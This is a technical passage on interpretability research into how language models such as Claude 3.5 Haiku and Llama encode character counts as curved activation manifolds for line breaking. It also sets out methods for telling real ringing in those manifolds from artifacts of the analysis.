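T-Tech calls its probe results for open models correlational. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve from Haiku to test whether the model uses it. At one early layer, they zeroed out the part of the residual stream that lies along the top k principal components of the 150 mean activation vectors. As a control, they deleted k random directions instead. They measured the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

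Deleting the count directions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The paper plots the effect but doesn't state its size in the text. Zeroing part of a vector can cause general damage by pushing the model into a state it never normally reaches, but that would have harmed other predictions too. The deleted directions might also carry unrelated features, though Gurnee and colleagues consider this less of a problem for character counts because the count directions are active so much of the time.

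Todd and colleagues obtained a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B, where three components account for 96.8% of the variation among the mean vectors at layer 5. Deleting these three components made the model's line breaks miss their target by much more, measured in characters, at every width tested. Deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

The timing of the effect during training also suggests that the model uses the curve. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break synthetic text at a fixed width. Deleting the count subspace did nothing early in training, but it did more and more harm as the curve formed and the model began to break lines accurately.

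A weaker test measures only whether a probe still works after the representation is changed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They replaced a token's coordinates along the top three directions with those of a token with a different value. Probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as it did with random directions. They point out that this shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

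### Substituting another count

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Haiku a false count. In the "aluminum" prompt, where the count is 42 and the limit is 50, the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. They replaced the internal vector x with

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the mean activation vector for count c. They did this at three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, "also" and "called", keeping the count for "also" six characters lower so that the two stayed consistent. With its space, "aluminum" takes nine characters, so it fits if the count is 41 or less.

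Switching the model's vector from one count to another changed its line-break decision, even when the switch affected only the part of the vector in the six-dimensional subspace. The paper again shows the effect as a plot. This test is better evidence than deletion that points on the curve stand for particular counts, because it moves the model from one plausible count to another.

Changing part of a vector can give misleading results, however. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a toy network in which one unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and another is connected to the output but normally doesn't vary. If a researcher changes the network along the diagonal between these two units, variation in the first changes the second and therefore the output, although the network normally uses a third unit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites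 a case from a real model in which changing one such direction reduced the preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while replacing the component's whole output gave −8% on the same measure.

This is an unlikely explanation for Haiku's result. The six dimensions hold 95% of the variation among the mean vectors, so a substitution restricted to them usually makes nearly the same change as adding the full difference between two means. The team also chose the directions by PCA rather than training them to maximize the effect. A stricter check would replace the entire internal vector with one from a real prompt that has a different count.

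Another test changes the prompt instead of editing vectors. Some of Haiku's counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to the string "@@", which marks locations in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line length, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly related to code, and many of these also drew the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break. These results support the proposed counting mechanism but provide little evidence about the shape of the curve.

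### Along the curve or straight across

A researcher can test whether the model uses the curve itself, and not only the space around it, by comparing two routes between the same values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) defines both routes. Linear steering moves in a straight line between two internal vectors, while manifold steering follows the curve.

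The routes can differ a great deal. In the idealised encoding with five equally strong dimensions, similarity is zero at lag 30, so the vectors for 20 and 80 are both at right angles to the vector for 50. Their midpoint is therefore also at right angles to it, even though 50 is halfway between 20 and 80. If Haiku's later layers use the curve, that midpoint should not act like a count of 50.

Sarfati and colleagues studied how Llama-3.2-1B represents the averages it infers from lists of numbers. Moving in a straight line from one average's representation to another's produced predictions that didn't match the intended bell-shaped distribution, while moving along the curve kept them much closer to it. Gurnee and colleagues substituted only mean vectors, which lie on the count curve, so they didn't test what happens off the curve.

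### How boundary heads compare count and width

To break a line in the right place, Haiku has to compare the current count with the line width. It represents the line width at the line breaks. An attention head makes such comparisons with two linear maps. One turns the current token's vector into a query, and the other turns each earlier token's vector into a key. Their dot product is the attention score, and a softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

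The query and key maps of one boundary head raise the highest cosine similarity between count and width probes from about 0.25 to nearly 1. They pair each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Because the match depends on the difference between the count and the width, the same head works for any width.

The first boundary head isn't enough to distinguish every count of characters remaining, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. A second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum forms a curve in two dimensions that separates all these counts. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding the first head, they correctly predicted that there would be others.

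When the deletion and substitution experiments were repeated on this two-dimensional curve, deleting it mainly hurt the prediction of line breaks, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the decision in the "aluminum" prompt. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

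One weakness of the alignment result is that it comes from probe weights. The weights that best predict a count can point in a different direction from the vectors that encode it, and the head acts on those vectors. The comparison with a random head shows that the pattern depends on the boundary head's weights, but applying the same maps to the mean activation vectors would be a more direct test.

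### Why one linear map can slide the whole curve

A boundary head has to shift every count by about the same amount with a single linear map. A curve made of waves allows this. Take

v(θ) = (a₀, a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ),

where θ is a count's angle on the circle. For a shift of α, the addition formulas give

cos m(θ + α) = cos mα cos mθ − sin mα sin mθ,

sin m(θ + α) = sin mα cos mθ + cos mα sin mθ.

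The multipliers cos mα and sin mα depend on the shift α but not on the count, so the same matrix R(α) shifts every point: R(α)v(θ) = v(θ + α). The matrix leaves the first coordinate unchanged and rotates the first pair of remaining coordinates by α and the second pair by 2α. For 150 values on a circle, a shift of five counts requires rotations of 12 and 24 degrees.

Suppose the key map sends width w to v(w), and the query map sends count i to the point for i + ε. If s is the similarity profile, the attention score is proportional to

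s(w − i − ε),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. Different heads can use different values of ε.

Gurnee and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the 150-dimensional target. Shifting every coordinate by one place turns each value's vector into the next value's vector. This shift leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so it also preserves the subspace spanned by the strongest waves. After projection onto that subspace, the shift still moves each value's point along the curve to the next.

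Most bent curves have no single matrix M that sends every point to the next. If such a matrix exists, the whole curve follows from its first point, because vᵢ = Mⁱ⁻¹v₁. In six dimensions, the first seven points normally determine M, and each of the other 143 points must lie exactly where M sends the point before it. A curve with an arbitrary bend in the middle would not meet this condition.

The similarity matrix shows whether a rotation or reflection can move every point one step along the curve. If similarity depends only on lag, points 1 to 149 have the same table of dot products as points 2 to 150, so some rotation or reflection maps each point to the next. This requires the matrix to be constant along each line parallel to the diagonal, but it doesn't require ringing. Such a map also exists for an encoding whose similarity decays exponentially with lag.

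Haiku meets the condition only approximately, because its bands widen with the count. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to illustrate widening, a rotation that shifts count 40 by 5 characters would shift count 140 by about 11. The head would then detect the boundary earlier on wide lines. In a matrix of counts against widths, the line of best matches would drift away from the diagonal.

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar heads by comparing the distances between mean vectors before and after the query map. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. The highest scores in Qwen3-4B were 0.80 for indentation and 0.72 for the size of numbers. The most strongly twisting heads kept the indentation levels largely in order, but not the number sizes. A pure rotation changes no distances, so a head that slid the curve perfectly along itself would score zero. A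 low score therefore doesn't rule out a boundary head.

### Ringing in the attention scores

Since the attention score follows the similarity profile, ringing in the profile also appears in the scores. With a line width of 100, an offset of 5 and the encoding with five equally strong dimensions, the score peaks at a count of 95, is lowest near 52, and at 20 rises again to a fifth of its peak. The rise at 20 is interference, because the line is still far from full.

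The softmax weakens it. Suppose the score is 10 at the peak, and the head's only alternative is another token with a fixed score of 5. The line break then receives these shares of attention:

| Similarity | Score | Attention to the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 1.00 | 10 | 99.3% |
| Rebound, 0.20 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Zero | 0 | 0.7% |
| Trough, −0.25 | −2.5 | 0.06% |

The negative band has little effect, since the head would not attend to the line break even at a similarity of zero. The positive band has a larger effect, though still much smaller than its height in the similarity matrix suggests.

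How well the softmax suppresses the interference depends on the other keys in the text. If the text contained ten earlier line breaks with the same key, together they would receive 33% of the attention at the rebound. Doubling all the scores would cut this to 2.4%. Gurnee and colleagues say that the softmax makes Haiku robust to the interference, which is plausible for large scores, but they do not report how much attention the outer bands receive.

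### Countdown heads in Llama

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* looked for a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The first task was to write a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word, such as "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model almost always wrote the exact number. At 24 words, its median error was less than four words.

To find where the model stores the target, the researchers copied internal vectors from a prompt with a short target into one with a longer target. From about layer 4, copying the vector at "-word", the token after the number, made the model much more likely to end the sentence at the shorter length. After layer 18, the effect almost disappeared, so the model must have moved the target information to later tokens by then.

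Three heads in layer 18 moved far more information from that token than the others did. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output peaks just before the target. Haiku's boundary heads divide the work in a similar way.

In the second task, the model had to infer the length. Each prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. The researchers replaced the vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, almost as accurately as if the prompt had contained the shorter strings. Replacing whole vectors avoids the problem of dormant directions in a subspace.

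The three heads share one set of keys, which represent length similarly across tasks. Between pairs of prompt types, the best-matching lengths fall close to a straight line, with an r² of 0.93 to 0.97. For two of the heads, queries best match keys when the position equals the target length, while the third matches early positions with longer targets. All the comparisons show the slight rebound described earlier, away from the diagonal.

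Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. This study agrees with the Haiku one and used a different model, but the two are not independent because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both. The copying experiments show that the stored length controls the output, but the evidence for the bands is observational, and the study reports no experiment that disables the three heads or changes the outer bands.

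### GPT-2 can do without fine position vectors

GPT-2 small, by contrast, seems to depend little on exact positions along its curve. Its 1,024 position vectors form a helix, but giving every block of ten positions the same averaged vector leaves the output almost unchanged. The model still repeats a two-word string in the right order with more than 99% confidence. Performance starts to degrade only with blocks of about 50 or 100. This is surprising because the model has previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one and might be expected to depend on exact positions.

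The model can also get information about token order from the fact that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Early heads use this to build a new position signal, which forms a different helix in later layers. Averaging this second helix over blocks of ten positions just before layer 2 badly disrupts a previous-token head in that layer. The same change just before layer 4 has little effect on the sharpest previous-token head, which mostly combines the results of earlier ones.

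The early previous-token heads also use the helix differently from boundary heads. Their queries point along the curve, so scores rise steadily towards later positions. The model blocks all tokens after the current one, and the heads give the current token a low score. The previous token therefore scores highest, so the heads don't need a peak at a particular lag.

So a clear curve in the weights doesn't show that the model needs the curve's fine detail, and whether the model needs it can vary by layer. The experiment provides little evidence about broad bands, however, because averaging over ten positions removes fine differences but preserves slow ripples. A wave that repeats every 300 positions keeps 99.8% of its height.

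### Testing the outer bands themselves

Todd and colleagues came closer to testing the curve's shape. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B and trained them only to move its count vectors towards an ideal helix made of one circle and a straight line. The average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, although the training never scored the model's predictions. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error further, to 4.6.

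The improved helix accounted for little of this gain. Copying its three coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Training on the helix raised the share of variation that the ideal helix explained from 69% to 93%, while ordinary training raised it only to 73%. Training on the geometry must have caused other useful changes. The target contained none of the faster waves that produce ringing, so the improvement didn't depend on strengthening them along the trained directions. But the training left all other directions free, so the result doesn't show that faster waves are useless.

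Removing the faster waves from Haiku wouldn't settle the question either. In the five-dimensional example, letting their strengths fade lowers the rebound from 0.20 to 0.11, but it also reduces the angle between neighbouring counts from 3.4 to 2.9 degrees, which makes them harder to tell apart. If performance dropped, the cause could be the weaker band or the smaller angle.

A cleaner test would edit a boundary head's attention scores, leaving the central peak alone and changing only the scores where the count and width fall in a positive outer band. Those scores would be lowered to the level they have when the count and width are far apart. If line breaking improved, the band was causing harm. If it got worse, the model was using the band. If it didn't change, the band was neither helping nor hurting.

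## Which checks separate a real curve from an artifact?

Bands that come from the model's own curve appear in unprocessed mean vectors, stay at the same lags when the range of counts changes, and are stronger than the bands that smooth random data produce under the same analysis. No single check excludes every artifact, so it makes sense to start with the easiest. Often the bands disappear in an early check, and the analyst can skip the rest.

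### 1. Go back to the unprocessed vectors

One check is to average the activations for each count, without smoothing, projecting or whitening, and then compute the cosines between these means in the full activation space, both before and after centring. Mean vectors are a better starting point than probes because probe training can exaggerate the fast waves.

A genuine rebound appears in both the raw and the centred matrix. A rebound in the raw matrix rules out centring as its source, but it may span only a narrow range, such as 0.88 to 0.91, so the analyst has to stretch the colour scale to see it. If the bands appear only after projection, whitening or smoothing, that step probably created them.

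Ringing puts dark entries in stripes parallel to the diagonal, while centring a random walk produces a dark patch on each side of it and slightly brighter corners. If two halves of the documents give the same stripes, noise is an unlikely cause.

### 2. Change the range of counts

The next check is to repeat the analysis on counts 1 to 75 and compare the result with that for counts 1 to 150. The raw cosines for the first 75 counts don't change, because the vectors are the same, so the comparison tests the steps that use all the vectors at once: centring, removing a trend, PCA and whitening. Bands in the activations stay at the same lags, while waves produced by these steps get longer as the range grows.

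The waves stretch because the principal components are the waves that fit the range, as Park found for regular lattices. On a ring of n values, these waves have lengths n, n/2, n/3 and so on, so halving n halves each wavelength.

In a random walk with six whitened components, the middle row has a similarity of −0.46 at lag 30 when the walk has 150 steps, and at lag 15 when it has 75. An analyst should compare the lags of the bands and ignore their depths, because centring on a shorter range also changes the depths.

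The comparison works poorly for waves about as long as the range, such as those with periods of about 155 that T-Tech fitted to counts up to 150. If an analyst kept half the counts, a wave that simply stretched with the range would have a fitted period of about 77. But the same method would also fit a shorter period, about 93, to a fixed circle with a period of 155, because half a circle has a different centre from the whole. Periods of 77 and 93 are hard to distinguish in noisy data.

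Wrapping new text at 75 characters is a different experiment because it changes the model's input. If the bands then move, the model may encode position as a fraction of the line width, which would be a real code but not one for the character count.

### 3. Run the same analysis on surrogate data

Surrogate data show how much ringing the analysis produces when no real ringing is present. The analyst first chooses one measure, such as the rise from the first dip to the highest similarity after it, then puts each surrogate through the same steps as the real data. If none of 1,000 surrogates has a rise as large as the real data's, the p-value is about 0.001 for that kind of surrogate.

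| Surrogate data | Question it tests | Pattern without whitening or a sharp filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled count labels | Do the vectors depend on the count at all? | No bright diagonal |
| Noise with matched smoothness | Is similarity between neighbours enough? | One bright band |
| Random walk | Is gradual drift enough? | Broad decline, with brighter corners after centring |
| Curve with a smoothly falling spectrum | Is a rippled curve without a sharp cut-off enough? | Steady decline before centring |

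Shuffling the labels is too weak a check on its own because it destroys all structure, including the similarity between neighbouring counts, so any smooth encoding will beat the shuffled baseline, whether or not it rings. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, scored how well several shapes fit the internal vectors for calendar dates. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a circle scored 2.27 and a straight line 1.85, where higher is better. With shuffled labels, the circle scored about 1.0, which the straight line also beat easily, although it fits dates less well than a circle.

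One common way to make surrogate noise as smooth as the data is to keep the data's entire spectrum and randomise only the positions of the waves' peaks. But the spectrum determines the similarity profile, so these surrogates have the same ringing as the data and the test can never detect the ringing. A better surrogate matches only the width of the profile's central peak, for example by smoothing noise with a bell curve. It should also vary across the activation dimensions as single-token vectors do, because noise confined to a few dimensions forms bands by chance.

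Another surrogate gives every activation dimension a bump of the same shape but centres each one on a slightly different count, like the shifted neural responses in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Such shifts produce wave-like components, so this surrogate tests whether shifted copies of one response are enough to explain the waves that PCA finds.

### 4. Run it on control models

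One check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained model with the same architecture, using the same text. If the same bands appear, they probably come from the tokenizer, the architecture, the text or the analysis. If the bands appear only after training, those causes alone can't explain them. A plain bright diagonal in an untrained model is less surprising, because sliding-window attention can produce one.

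Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, used a randomly initialised model as a control when they looked for the order of text segments in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found a direction that ordered segments on one sequence of random tokens, then tested it on nine others. The trained model had a clear signal of order. The randomly initialised version had little, with or without rotary position embedding, so most of the signal must come from training.

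A trained model that fails the task can help check whether a fitted rotation indicates a working counting mechanism. T-Tech could fit a rotation to GPT-2's count vectors too, even though GPT-2 places few line breaks correctly, so a fitted rotation is weak evidence of such a mechanism. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a method that favours oscillating factors, can find rotation even in data that contain none.

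A model can encode a quantity without using it, so bands in a model that fails the task aren't necessarily artifacts. Tiblias and colleagues found well-formed shapes even in models that answered their questions no better than chance. Among three Llama models that did better than chance, clearer shapes went with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51), but this correlation disappeared when weaker models were included. An untrained model is therefore a better control for artifacts than a failing one. Comparison with a failing model is still useful for checking whether the bands go with success at the task.

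### 5. Compare the spacing with the dimension

If the waves are about equally strong, n counts in k dimensions should produce bands about n/k wide, with the first dip near lag 1.43n/k. To find k, the analyst can apply the earlier formula for effective dimension to the centred vectors and add one for the average that centring removed. k has to be measured before any projection, because a projection that acts as a sharp filter would make the spacing and the dimension agree automatically.

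The effective dimension is more informative than the total variation in the first few components. The first six components of a long random walk hold 91% of the variation, but its effective dimension is only 2.5, compared with 6 for six equally strong components. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues report that six components hold 95% of the variation. The share held by each component would help to distinguish the two cases, because the first would hold about 16% if all six were equal and 61% in a random walk.

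Three components hold 97.1% of the variation among Llama-3.1-8B's count vectors, so their effective dimension is at most 3.2. If the model's similarity matrix rings, the same calculation predicts a first dip near lag 50 or beyond.

If ripples have a fixed width in counts, half the range needs about half as many dimensions, so n/k stays roughly the same. But if the analyst always keeps and whitens six components, k is fixed, and halving the range also halves the band width.

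Agreement between spacing and dimension still doesn't determine the curve's shape. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) reanalysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. Two components explained about 94% of the variation, and their plot seemed to show a cluster. Methods based on cosine distance suggested a ring instead, but ordinary distances gave much weaker evidence for it. Scaling vectors to length one can create such a ring, because if a cloud of points is nearly flat and surrounds the origin, scaling moves every point close to a circle. An analyst who finds a loop in cosine distances should therefore look for it in the unscaled vectors too.

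### 6. Compare candidate shapes on held-out data

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), the method that Tiblias and colleagues introduced, tests how well a proposed shape predicts the distances between new vectors. It has four steps:

1. Choose a shape and write down the ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two labels. For a straight line this is |yᵢ − yⱼ|. For a circle whose labels run from 0 to 1, it is 2 sin(πδ), where δ is the shorter way round.
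2. Put the squared distances in a matrix D and compute B = −½HDH, where H subtracts the average from each row or column. The leading eigenvectors of B, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, give target points with approximately the chosen distances.
3. Use regression to find a linear map W from the centred activations to the target points, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Apply W to activations that the regression did not use, and calculate the stress,

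S = Σ (|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

A stress of zero means that the distances match perfectly. The scores quoted earlier are −log S, so higher scores mean a better fit.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and equally spaced clusters. In their prompts, they described three people's actions and asked, for example, who had acted first. Dates fitted a circle best in most models, while durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line. When they asked about seasons instead of order, the same dates formed clusters. The best-fitting shape can therefore depend on the task as well as the quantity.

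The scores were often close. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two circles scored 2.27 and 2.21, and the semicircle scored 2.15. Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, usually couldn't separate the best shape from the next few. The team then drew 500 bootstrap samples for each comparison, which gave a clear winner for every task but one. These samples all reused the same prompts, at most 500 for each model and task, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of prompt.

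None of the seven shapes has ripples, and the main analysis used only three dimensions. To test for ringing, an analyst could add a rippled shape with squared distances 2 − 2s(d), where s is the proposed similarity profile, and allow five or six dimensions. The five-dimensional rippled curve described earlier contains a perfect circle in two of its coordinates, so W can select them and fit a circle with zero stress. A good fit to a circle therefore doesn't exclude ripples. A good fit to a rippled shape does exclude a plain circle, because a plain circle fits the rippled shape with a stress of about 0.13 even without noise.

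SMDS also can't show whether the spectrum has a sharp edge. W can enlarge faint waves, so a curve with a fading spectrum can fit the rippled shape almost as well as one that rings, provided that noise doesn't hide the faint waves. The strengths of the waves have to be measured from the unscaled mean vectors. Splitting the data by document and leaving some counts out of the fit entirely makes the SMDS test stricter, because W is then tested on parts of the curve that weren't used to fit it.

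### Why good ordering does not establish curvature

Spectral seriation recovers an order from similarities alone. Archaeologists had the original problem: they wanted to date objects by how much they resembled one another. In the version that Pink and colleagues describe, each cosine c becomes a similarity (c + 1)/2. If S is the matrix of these similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method computes

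L = D − S

and takes the eigenvector with the smallest non-trivial eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector. This vector has one number for each item, and sorting the numbers gives the order. Kendall's τ compares that order with the true one: 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal.

A high τ shows that the vectors change systematically with the count, but they can do this along a straight line or a curve. The cosines between points on a line that misses the origin fall steadily with distance, so seriation orders them perfectly. A smooth random walk can also produce a high τ. Pink and colleagues found that one direction in a single attention head encoded much of the order of segments in a novel. Removing that direction reduced the model's accuracy at judging which segment came first by 10–15%.

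A low τ doesn't rule out curvature either. On a full circle, sorting by one coordinate mixes the two sides, and τ can be zero. Ringing also makes seriation less reliable. The Fiedler vector is guaranteed to give the right order if similarity never rises with distance from the diagonal, but ringing makes it rise again.

### A worked case

Suppose an analyst averages a hypothetical model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, centres them, keeps six principal components without whitening, and plots the cosine similarities between them. For pairs on either side of the middle, such as 57 and 93, similarity falls to −0.45 at lag 36, rises to −0.03 at lag 61, and falls again to −0.36 at lag 87. Centring or projection could have caused this apparent ringing.

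Removing the projection changes little because the six components hold 98% of the variation. Without centring, all the cosines are high, but they still dip to 0.88 at lag 36 and rise to 0.91 at lag 61. The two halves of the documents, analysed separately, give the same result. So neither the projection nor the centring created the rebound, and noise is unlikely to explain it.

With only counts 1 to 75, the dip stays near lag 36, whereas a wave whose wavelength scaled with the range would have moved it to lag 18. Centring on the shorter range deepens the dip to −0.94.

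The analyst then measures the rise after the dip, using only lags up to 75 because centring can brighten the corners of the matrix. The rise is about 0.4 in the real data. The largest rise among 1,000 random walks, 1,000 sets of smooth noise and 1,000 curves with exponential similarity is 0.06. The rise is 0.02 in an untrained copy of the model and 0.05 in a trained model that misses most line breaks.

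The effective dimension of the centred vectors is 5.6. Adding one for the average gives 6.6, which predicts a dip near lag 1.43 × 150/6.6, or about 33. The observed lag is 36, which is close given that the waves are not exactly equal in strength. For counts 1 to 75, the effective dimension falls to 2.6, as expected for ripples of fixed width. SMDS fits a rippled shape based on half the documents to the other half with a stress of 0.04.

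The analyst can conclude that the activations themselves contain a rippled curve with real ringing. If the dip had moved to lag 18, or the random walks had shown a similar rise, the analyst would have had to attribute the bands to the processing. The analyst still needs balanced samples to separate the character count from line width and token number, and only interventions can show whether the model uses the curve.

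### What each observation suggests

| Observation | Explanation it favours | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound in both raw and centred mean vectors | Ringing in the activations | Centring, projection or probe training |
| Bands only after whitening or a sharp filter | Processing of a smooth curve or noise | Ringing in the activations |
| Dark patches and brighter corners, only after centring | Centring on an interval | Ringing at a fixed lag |
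| Bands in probes but not in mean vectors | Probe training | Strong ringing in the activations |
| Bands differ between halves of the documents | Noise from small samples | A stable encoding |
| Lags stay fixed when the range changes | A pattern in the activations | Waves set by the range |
| Lags halve when the range halves | PCA with whitening, or trend removal | Ripples of fixed width |
| Rise no larger than in random walks | Gradual drift | Ringing beyond smoothness |
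| Same bands in an untrained model | Text, tokenizer, architecture or analysis | A learned count code |
| Bands return at full strength every ten numbers | A digit code | Damped ringing |
| Good ordering but no rebound | Any smooth encoding, including a straight line | Nothing about curvature |
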